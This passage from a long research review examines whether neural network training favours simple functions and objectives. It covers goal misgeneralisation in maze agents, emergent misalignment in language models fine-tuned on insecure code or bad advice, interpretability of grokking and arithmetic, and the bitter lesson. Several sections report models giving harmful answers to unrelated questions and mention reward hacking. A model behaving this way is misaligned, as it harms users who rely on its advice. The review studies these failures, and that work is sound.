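where η(R) is the prior probability of each reward function. The other treats the system as a device that follows a fixed rule, and averages over possible rules in the same way. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little reward but the first explanation predicts its actions better. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system which kept returning to the goal's old location was an agent. For a system that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point moved, the figure was about 0.07.

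The definition works well in that case, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define. This matters for claim (b) because a researcher who chose η to favour short reward functions would tend to find that agents had simple goals, just as Mindermann and Armstrong's observer can attribute very different preferences to the same person.

### Colour, shape and chance

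In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This looks like a preference for colour, the simpler feature, since the colour of a pixel is part of the agent's input while the agent has to work out a shape from many pixels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by training more than 1,000 agents. They found that the software in the original set-up shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem, and most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

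When the line was green instead of red, many agents now chose it over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial weights and the levels they saw. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow combines red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that most agents had learned to detect the line through one of these channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. The split between agents therefore need not mean that some had learned the shape and others the colour. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

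"Something bright in the green channel" is arguably even simpler than "something yellow", so a bias towards simplicity may have played a part. But the same goal with red in place of green is just as simple, and which of the two an agent learned depended on chance. Some results were also rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Developers could not tell from a general tendency towards simple goals which goal a particular system had learned.

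Colour may not even be simpler than shape for such agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, and found that shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. This agrees with earlier work on convolutional networks, the kind of image-processing network they used. They call the influential features salient, which describes what the networks responded to but doesn't independently measure simplicity.

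Brown and Young also tested whether the agents had anything that deserves to be called preferences. They put 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training. They then gave each object a score for each agent, so that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. No set of scores would describe an agent whose choices were erratic. Training had not required the agents to choose consistently, since they had only seen one object at a time. This result is some evidence that even small networks acquire objectives that extend coherently to new situations. The objectives resemble a ranking of many objects by their features more than a single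 target.

Most of these agents had trained in two stages, each with a different target. After the second stage, the agents still placed some value on features of the first target, even when the second stage never rewarded those features. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they valued the new target's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore significantly change an agent's final preferences.

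These order effects are hard to explain if training finds the shortest objective that fits the reward. The path of training affected the result in Brown and Young's mazes, whereas Carlsmith's example of a system that maximises hydrogen, whatever its training task, assumed that it would not. Brown and Young could still predict much of the agents' behaviour by simulating how a few numbers that determine an object's attractiveness would change during training. The agents' goals thus had a fairly simple structure, but it depended on their history.

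### How rare the deciding situations can be

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective outside training. The proof assumes that two objectives call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, and that the training method may produce any agent that is fully capable in training. It does not establish how likely this outcome is, which depends on the method's inductive biases. Training data are also rarely perfectly ambiguous. They may include a few situations in which the two objectives call for different behaviour, and the practical question is how many such situations are needed for the system to learn the intended objective.

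Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why including a few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy may not be enough to stop an agent from learning the proxy. Suppose each level is scored from 0 to 1 and the two goals call for different behaviour on a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training stops within ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this agent. For example, if one level in 1,000 distinguishes the goals and training stops within 0.01 of the best score, it may stop at an agent that fails completely on those levels.

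They tested ordinary training in three mazes with a mouse as the agent:

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

When fewer levels than this distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, the mouse tended to do well on the proxy and badly on the intended goal. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not always enough.

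Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not measure how simple the goals were, and they deliberately left inductive bias out of their theory. Still, the results across the mazes are what one would expect if simplicity helps a proxy. The top left corner is always in the same place, so going there is plausibly easier to learn than finding the cheese. A dish is just another object in the maze, with no obvious advantage over the cheese, and training overcame this proxy most easily. But performance in the dish maze also fell when distinguishing levels were rare enough, so a proxy may not need to be simpler than the intended goal to cause trouble. The mazes also differ in other ways, including how much reward the mouse loses by pursuing the wrong goal.

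They propose training against an adversary instead, a second process that chooses the levels. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, where the agent's score falls furthest short of the best possible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner, and the mouse will have to learn to find it. They prove that an agent within ε of the best possible result against a perfect adversary is also within ε of the best score on any distribution of levels, including the one it meets after training.

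Real adversaries are imperfect, but in the corner maze every version of the method produced mice that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. The most flexible adversary could edit levels as well as choose them. Given the exact best possible score, calculated by a program written for each maze, it succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because high scores on the distinguishing levels were too rare for accurate estimates. The method also needs a reliable reward on those levels, and if training contains no distinguishing levels, the adversary can help only if its edits can create some.

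Both methods used the same reward function, but they differed in how often training used situations where pursuing the two goals leads to different behaviour. If the proxies did have an advantage from simplicity, a modest amount of well-chosen evidence could overcome it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect in language models that looks like goal misgeneralisation on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what to do about being bored. When training a language model on narrowly harmful data makes it behave badly in unrelated areas too, this is called emergent misalignment. Training on matched control datasets did not have this effect.

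Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Anders Woodruff even produced it by training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with reward hacking can also cause it.

A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn "give bad advice about medicine" or "give bad advice", since both rules fit the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2026) compared narrow and general solutions of this kind. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: the general solution was much easier to achieve, according to measures of efficiency and stability. This is probably the most direct evidence that a language model's training favours a broad objective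 because it is in some sense simpler.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for narrower solutions, by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time as they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. None of the runs produced meaningfully better behaviour on unrelated questions with a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, broad misbehaviour increased as the model fitted the narrow data better. However, none of the runs rewarded good behaviour on other questions. The experiment suggests that ordinary training reliably finds the broad solution on this dataset, but it can't show that narrow solutions don't exist.

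### Why a general change can be simpler than a narrow one

"Behave badly everywhere" could be simpler than "give bad medical advice", even though it changes far more of the model's behaviour, because it has no condition. The narrow rule requires the model to give bad advice if the question is about medicine and good advice otherwise.

A small calculation illustrates the point. Suppose that a model represents each request for advice by two numbers. The first is 3 for every request and reflects what they all have in common. The second is 1 if the request is about medicine and 0 if it isn't. Fine-tuning learns two weights, multiplies them by these numbers and adds the results to get a shift towards bad advice. All the training examples are medical, and the training objective is satisfied when the shift on them is 2. Many pairs of weights achieve this:

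| Solution | Weights | Shift on medical questions | Shift on cooking questions | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Fully general | 0.67 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Smallest change | 0.6 and 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.40 |

Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero reaches the last solution. Every training example increases the first weight three times as fast as the second, because its first number is three times as large. The trained model therefore gives bad advice about cooking 90% as strongly as it does about medicine, although no training example mentioned cooking. The narrow solution fits the data equally well, but its sum of squared weights is ten times as large. If requests had less in common, that ratio would be smaller and less of the bad advice would spread.

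This is only an illustration, since a real model has billions of weights and many layers. It assumes that the model already has a way to shift its answers towards bad advice in general, which also matters in practice. The assumption is plausible for a model trained on human writing, because "behave badly" then has low conditional complexity, just as "be kind" does.

Some evidence supports this assumption. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in a model with 14 billion parameters while keeping its original weights fixed. In one version they trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition whose effect on a weight matrix is the product of two lists of numbers. Such a small addition could hardly contain an account of human wrongdoing, so most of that knowledge must come from the original model. In earlier work, OpenAI researchers found internal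 features that resemble misaligned characters and showed that activating them controls the effect.

Emergent misalignment is therefore a poor example of a squiggle maximiser, because the resulting behaviour draws on complicated human concepts, even though training may well have favoured the shorter addition to the model.

### How general the general solution is

The phrase "behave badly everywhere" also exaggerates what these models do. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that how much the misbehaviour spreads to other questions depends on how closely they resemble the training data. They took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each question was from the average representation of the training questions. After fine-tuning, another model rated the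 harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100.

The closer questions received more harmful answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. It was only −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The calculation with two weights behaves similarly, because questions that have more in common with the training examples receive a larger shift.

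The figure of −0.73 probably overstates the relationship somewhat. Li and colleagues report the best-performing layer of each model and average the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the variation between individual answers. The ratings also correlated only at about 0.6 with those of human annotators. In the three advice datasets, the closer questions tended to be more open-ended, which might itself leave more room for harm. However, the pattern also appeared with the insecure code, where this last problem did not arise.

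Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in a different format while keeping the content, for instance turning bad medical advice into a program that returns the same advice. The code versions caused on average 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions. If training had installed a general objective to do harm, the format of the examples should have made little difference.

They also question the earlier proposal by Soligo and colleagues that models trained on different harmful datasets share an internal direction for misbehaviour. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing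 the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.28%.

A popular explanation is that models fine-tuned on insecure code adopt an evil persona. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing them with models instructed to be evil. The instructed models gave more harmful answers on average, but the harm did not vary consistently with distance from the insecure code. A model playing an evil character thus differs measurably from one that has picked up bad habits in training. Rao and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but that their responses to a standard test of harmful requests changed little. A general objective to do harm ought to affect both.

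These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning activates a single evil goal, but they are compatible with a narrow solution requiring a larger change to the model than a broad one. The smallest change in the calculation above falls between completely narrow and completely general, and its effect on a new question depends on how the model already represents that question.

Earlier training also matters in other ways. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activations for a question, recorded before the harmful fine-tuning, could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how well it behaved on that question afterwards. This was true of activations from both the model trained to follow instructions and the pre-trained model it came from. On two large sets of questions, the fine-tuned models' behaviour also correlated modestly with that of the pre-trained model, at about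 0.3 on average.

One possible explanation for emergent misalignment is forgetting. Fine-tuning on any new material can weaken the good behaviour that safety training added, and some of the behaviour that remains may come from pre-training. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this using two datasets from a chemistry forum. One contained the answer to each question with the most positive votes, and the other contained the answer with the most negative votes. The unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but the popular answers also caused some, even though they presumably contained no bad objective for the model to learn. If forgetting causes part of the effect, measurements of emergent misalignment overstate how readily models acquire new objectives.

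### Whether good behaviour spreads too

If models generalise bad behaviour because an unconditional rule is simpler than a conditional one, they should generalise good behaviour for the same reason. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) provides a clear example. It trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, then tested it with the coin anywhere in the level. The agent went for the coin wherever it was. The training levels also fitted the rule "collect the coin if it is near the end", but the intended goal was simply "collect the coin". Once the training levels had ruled out "go to the end", a preference for simple rules would favour the intended goal.

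For language models, the closest equivalent is realignment, in which researchers take a model with emergent misalignment and fine-tune it on good behaviour in one area. Rao and colleagues trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good answers to the same kind of question, and then on the bad advice again. At regular intervals they asked it eight questions unrelated to the training data and sampled 50 answers to each. Forty examples of good advice appeared to be enough to cause a steep fall in the rate of misaligned answers, and in some runs the rate stayed low even when training on bad advice resumed.

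Rao and colleagues then noticed that their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and a second round of bad advice could now misalign the model again. The original result had therefore depended largely on the length of the answers rather than their moral content. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The model still went through cycles of misalignment and realignment, so narrow good training improved its answers to unrelated questions.

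Even with matched lengths, realignment is a weak test, because the good financial advice may only have restored behaviour that the model had learned in earlier safety training. The popular chemistry answers are a possible counterexample, since training on good answers in one subject made the model's behaviour elsewhere worse. They aren't a clean test either, because a chemistry answer can be excellent without showing concern for the person who asked. A better experiment would start from a model without safety training, fine-tune it on considerate behaviour in one area, and compare it with a model fine-tuned on neutral answers of equal length and competence. If the considerate model also behaved better in other areas, that would be good evidence that the tendency behind emergent misalignment can also improve a model's behaviour.

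## What trained networks look like inside

The experiments described so far compare a network's inputs with its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also examine its weights and the activity of its units to work out which algorithm it runs. If training strongly favoured simplicity, we might expect them to find compact algorithms, with one mechanism for each regularity in the data. Claim (a), that trained networks compute simple functions, doesn't quite require this, because a function can have low Kolmogorov complexity even if the network computes it with a much longer algorithm than necessary.

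### A compact algorithm for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known compact algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Their clock had 113 positions, which gives 12,769 possible problems, and the main network trained on 30% of them.

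The network soon got all its training problems right but nearly all unseen problems wrong, so it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen problems rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that the network had learned. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/P, where P is the number of positions on the clock and k is a whole number called the frequency. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using the identity

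cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

In the example this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°, the position of 2 on the clock. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.

With 113 positions, the neighbours would score 0.998, very close to the correct answer's score of 1. The network therefore adds up scores from several frequencies. If we add k = 5 to the example, each hour corresponds to a turn of 150°, so 1 and 3 score −0.87 at this frequency and their totals are zero. The correct answer has a total of 2, and the best wrong answers, 4 and 12, have a total of 1. The main network relied on five of the 56 distinct frequencies available.

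Removing any of the five frequencies made the network worse, and removing everything else from its output reduced its loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in one layer with simple formulas, each based on a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a tidy-looking pattern alone, because they test whether the network depends on the pattern.

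### What made the network drop its memorised answers

The network memorised the training data before it learned the compact algorithm. Nanda and colleagues divide the training into three phases. The network memorised the data in the first 1,400 passes, built the trigonometric mechanism over the next 8,000, and removed the memorised answers between about 9,400 and 14,000. Its performance on unseen problems improved suddenly in the last phase, after the mechanism had formed.

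They attribute the change to weight decay, a common form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once the network had memorised the training data, the training loss alone would have changed it little. The trigonometric mechanism needed smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favoured it. This resembles the case in singular learning theory where two solutions have equal losses and complexity alone determines which is favoured. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without any regularisation these networks did not grok at all.

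The bias towards a compact algorithm therefore depended on weight decay, which the designers had added. But *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which networks grokked without weight decay, and even while their weights were growing. Nanda and colleagues also found that with enough training data, performance on seen and unseen problems improved together, with no delay.

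Other networks have learned related algorithms. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a model that does modular addition with images of numbers. The number of frequencies varies between networks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that simple networks without attention used every available frequency (about half the number of positions on the clock), while one-layer transformers used far fewer. Changing the training settings could also produce different circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a computation) for the same task.

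Networks that learned modular multiplication used a compact algorithm, although they appeared at first to use every frequency at once, which made them seem like a counterexample. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent disorder came from the method of analysis. Multiplication becomes addition if we replace each number by its logarithm. On a clock with seven positions, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When we analyse the networks in terms of these logarithms, few frequencies remain. How simple a mechanism looks can depend on how we describe it, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, so a failure to find compact structure is weak evidence that there is none.

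### Whether large models converge

Nobody can yet reverse-engineer a whole large model in this way, but researchers can compare models with each other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that models with different designs and training data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. They suggest that these representations are converging on a statistical model of the reality that generates the data, and they attribute the convergence to training larger models on more data and more tasks. They also think this statistical model may be relatively simple, in line with simplicity bias, if scientists are right that the fundamental laws of nature are simple.

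Later work disagrees about how much of this convergence is real. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that different similarity measures give inconsistent results and that there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards. Gröger and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original finding in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their criticism is that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as the space of possible correlations expands.

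Even if models do converge, that would be only indirect evidence of simplicity bias. Two models might form similar representations because they learned from similar data, or because both accurately represent the same complicated facts. Convergence also concerns how models represent the world, not what their objectives are.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of a much larger task, and researchers have found less tidy structure inside them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama3-8B. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and identified which components mattered by replacing each one's activity with its activity on a different problem and checking whether the answer changed. The circuit they identified accounted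 for 96% of the model's performance on these problems, and about 200 units (1.5%) in each of its later layers were enough.

Most of these units implemented partial rules, which Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics. One unit, for example, was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule could. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the important units to at least one type of rule.

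They then disabled all the units for one type of rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, average accuracy fell 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. We would expect some accuracy to remain if each answer depends on several rules. When they instead disabled the units for all the rules relevant to a problem, disabling 25 units per layer was enough to reduce accuracy almost to zero in the model whose training they followed.

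That model, Pythia-6.9B, showed no sign of grokking arithmetic. Its final set of rules developed gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, and the rules caused most of its correct answers throughout that period. Training apparently refined the partial rules without replacing them with a general algorithm.

This result is compatible with a bias towards simple patterns. Each rule is simple and reduces the loss a little as soon as the network learns it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks retain the simple patterns they learn early, and a network that keeps adding such patterns could end up with a complicated mechanism. If so, a preference for simplicity at each step would not produce the simplest overall solution.

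This study's findings may not generalise far. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule themselves, and counted a unit as following a rule if their overlap exceeded 60%. As the work on multiplication shows, a different description might reveal more order. The models also read numbers of up to three digits as single symbols, while the methods children learn at school work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read digits separately might do arithmetic differently.

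### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A network can also predict almost perfectly without learning the short law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. All the orbits followed Newton's laws, which can be written in a few lines. The transformer's predictions of later positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions.

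To find out whether the model had learned these laws, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on small new tasks and examined how it generalised to unseen cases. This method tests the model's behaviour rather than its weights, but it is meant to reveal what the model has learned to treat as alike. One task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

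They next fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predicted forces. Newton's formula is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores the distance altogether. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

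The model probably doesn't follow these strange formulas internally. This kind of search will return some formula even if the predictions contain large, irregular errors, and the formula could then easily change between samples. The poor predictions are the stronger evidence that the model hadn't organised its knowledge around Newtonian forces.

Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict moves in the board game Othello. They then tested whether the networks treated two sequences of moves alike when both led to the same board, and distinguished them when they led to different boards. The networks were more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. When one model had to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong, but its board still allowed the right set of legal moves. The model had simplified the board by keeping what it needed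 to predict the next move and losing some of the rest, so the training objective determined what it preserved.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure with orbits came largely from how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so before training the model had no information about which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates only roughly from the trained model's representations of these symbols, with an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Without accurate positions, a model can't work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

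In a simpler task, they measured how the error in this internal map depended on the amount of data D and the number of intervals V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

According to this formula, a model with ten times as many intervals needs about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The model then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done before Newton. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

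Both solutions are simple. An ellipse compactly describes a whole orbit, while Newton's law is compact when only the last few positions are known. The orbits obeyed the same law in both cases, but the designers' choices about input and memory determined which solution the model learned.

### The same picture from different machinery

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that produce nearly the same output, whereas the tests on orbits compare a model with a law it might have learned. Each network draws one picture by taking the position of a point and returning its colour. A unit's activity across all the points also forms a picture, so researchers can see what each unit contributes.

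One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program made small random changes to the networks that generated them. Visitors had no fixed target and followed whatever interested them. The networks started small and grew over many generations. Kumar and colleagues took three of these pictures, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and used gradient descent to train new networks to reproduce them.

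The new networks had the same layers and types of unit as the originals, but started from random weights. After 100,000 steps, the copied skull looked identical to the original. The original network had only 24 distinct internal patterns, and left-right symmetry appeared in its early layers. The copy contained a patchwork of irregular patterns, and symmetry appeared only in its final output. Changing a single weight in the original could make the skull wink or open its mouth, but in the copy it produced meaningless distortions.

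Kumar and colleagues call the copy's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. They checked whether the order was hidden, as it was with modular multiplication, by describing the units' activity in a different set of coordinates and by changing weights in random directions. The disorder remained, and it also appeared in networks with a more conventional type of unit.

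The new network could represent the orderly solution exactly, but the training objective scored only the match to the picture, so it did not steer gradient descent towards that solution. This is consistent with earlier findings that random weights tend to produce simple functions. Those findings concern how many weight settings compute each function, and most of the settings that compute a given simple function may well be disorderly.

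The reason the Picbreeder networks are orderly is less clear. Human preferences may have introduced some of the simple structure, since people like symmetry and may have chosen symmetrical ancestors long before anyone saw a skull. Starting with small networks probably helped too. But in earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, the same evolutionary algorithm produced larger networks when it had to match a Picbreeder image as a fixed target. This suggests that aiming directly at a target matters, whether or not the search uses gradient descent.

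The comparison covers three pictures, and order is judged largely by eye. Kumar and colleagues extend their hypothesis to language models, but the evidence there is thin. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Its arithmetic may have become more unified, or it may have been trained on enough examples to cover both cases.

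Follow-up studies suggest that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks under some conditions. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds that this happens at some combinations of network depth and connection density. Sheppard and colleagues instead changed the training objective. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity, and rewarded the first when that activity was easy to compress. The network that drew the butterfly had visibly more regular internal patterns after this change.

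They also applied the method to a transformer learning modular division. Adding it to weight decay reduced the median number of training steps before grokking by a factor of about 12. That figure counts only the transformer's steps, so the reduction in total computation may be smaller. Still, if ordinary training already strongly favoured compact mechanisms, explicitly rewarding them should have made much less difference.

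How orderly a network is inside may matter even when its output is the same. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that orderly networks are better at retaining what they have learned when trained on something new. But Kumar and colleagues stress that the shortest representation isn't necessarily a good one. For example, the most compressed description of a skull might have no separate part for the jaw, which anyone who wanted to open the mouth would need.

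### Plans and objectives

Claim (b), that trained systems acquire simple objectives, would be easier to test if researchers could find an objective inside a network and measure it. The closest work so far concerns planning. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless move may make the puzzle unsolvable. Several teams have studied a network that learned the game through reinforcement learning, without a built-in planning procedure. The network is recurrent, which means it carries an internal state from one step to the next.

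*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained a simple model, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity the direction in which a box would later move from each square. Altering the activity to change this prediction also changed the boxes' later movements. The network therefore uses the information as a plan, which it sometimes revises before acting. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found similar plans in a less capable version of the network, which also seemed to refine them over successive internal steps.

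*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes part of the mechanism, in which many of the network's channels directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. Giving the network extra computation by showing it the opening position ten times before it moves raises its success rate by 4.7%.

An objective differs from a plan, however, because it determines which plans are better than others. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found no mechanism that compares plans by their value, and only very limited evidence of search. The network could have learned to extend promising paths without representing the aim of the game in any particular place.

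Few studies have located a learned objective inside a network. Langosco and colleagues came close when they found that the critic in their CoinRun agent assigned high value to the end wall, but the actor that chose the moves had apparently learned something else. A convincing demonstration would identify the part of a network that represents its goal, alter that part, and show that the network then pursues a different goal just as competently. Some networks may have no such part, because the goal is spread across the same components that work out how to reach it. Hubinger's sum of the complexities of the goal, the world model and the optimisation procedure would then have no separate term for the goal, and it would be unclear what a bias towards simple goals could act on.

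## The design history of hardware, software and models

Claim (c) is that engineers replace hand-specified structure with search as methods improve. Engineers publish their designs, so this claim is easier to check than one about the goals inside a network. We can also check whether the objective changed when engineers removed the hand-specified structure.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known version of claim (c) in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His main reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it will keep improving, while those that rely on researchers' knowledge eventually stop improving.

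Sutton bases the lesson on four historical observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run, the gains level off and the approach even holds back progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning. In 1997, for example, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

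On Sutton's account, the part of a system that engineers write becomes simpler while the part that training produces becomes more complicated. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. They should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity. His view is therefore close to the opposite of the idea that optimisation produces simple systems.

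Sutton's lesson is also about how to perform a task, and he doesn't suggest that computation should choose the task. The lesson is hard to refute because he sets no date for the long run, so a defender can always call the success of a hand-built design temporary. His own examples also contain structure that people chose. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances.

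### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Four game-playing programs from DeepMind are a good test, because each later one did without some human knowledge that an earlier one had used. AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, began by imitating people. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. The network was right 57.0% of the time with all its input features, some of which people had designed, and still 55.7% of the time with only the board and the previous moves.

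Next, a copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had only imitated people. During play, AlphaGo also used a tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends most of its time on promising ones. The imitating network worked better inside this search, even though it was the weaker player on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of good moves, whereas training for wins concentrates on the single best move.

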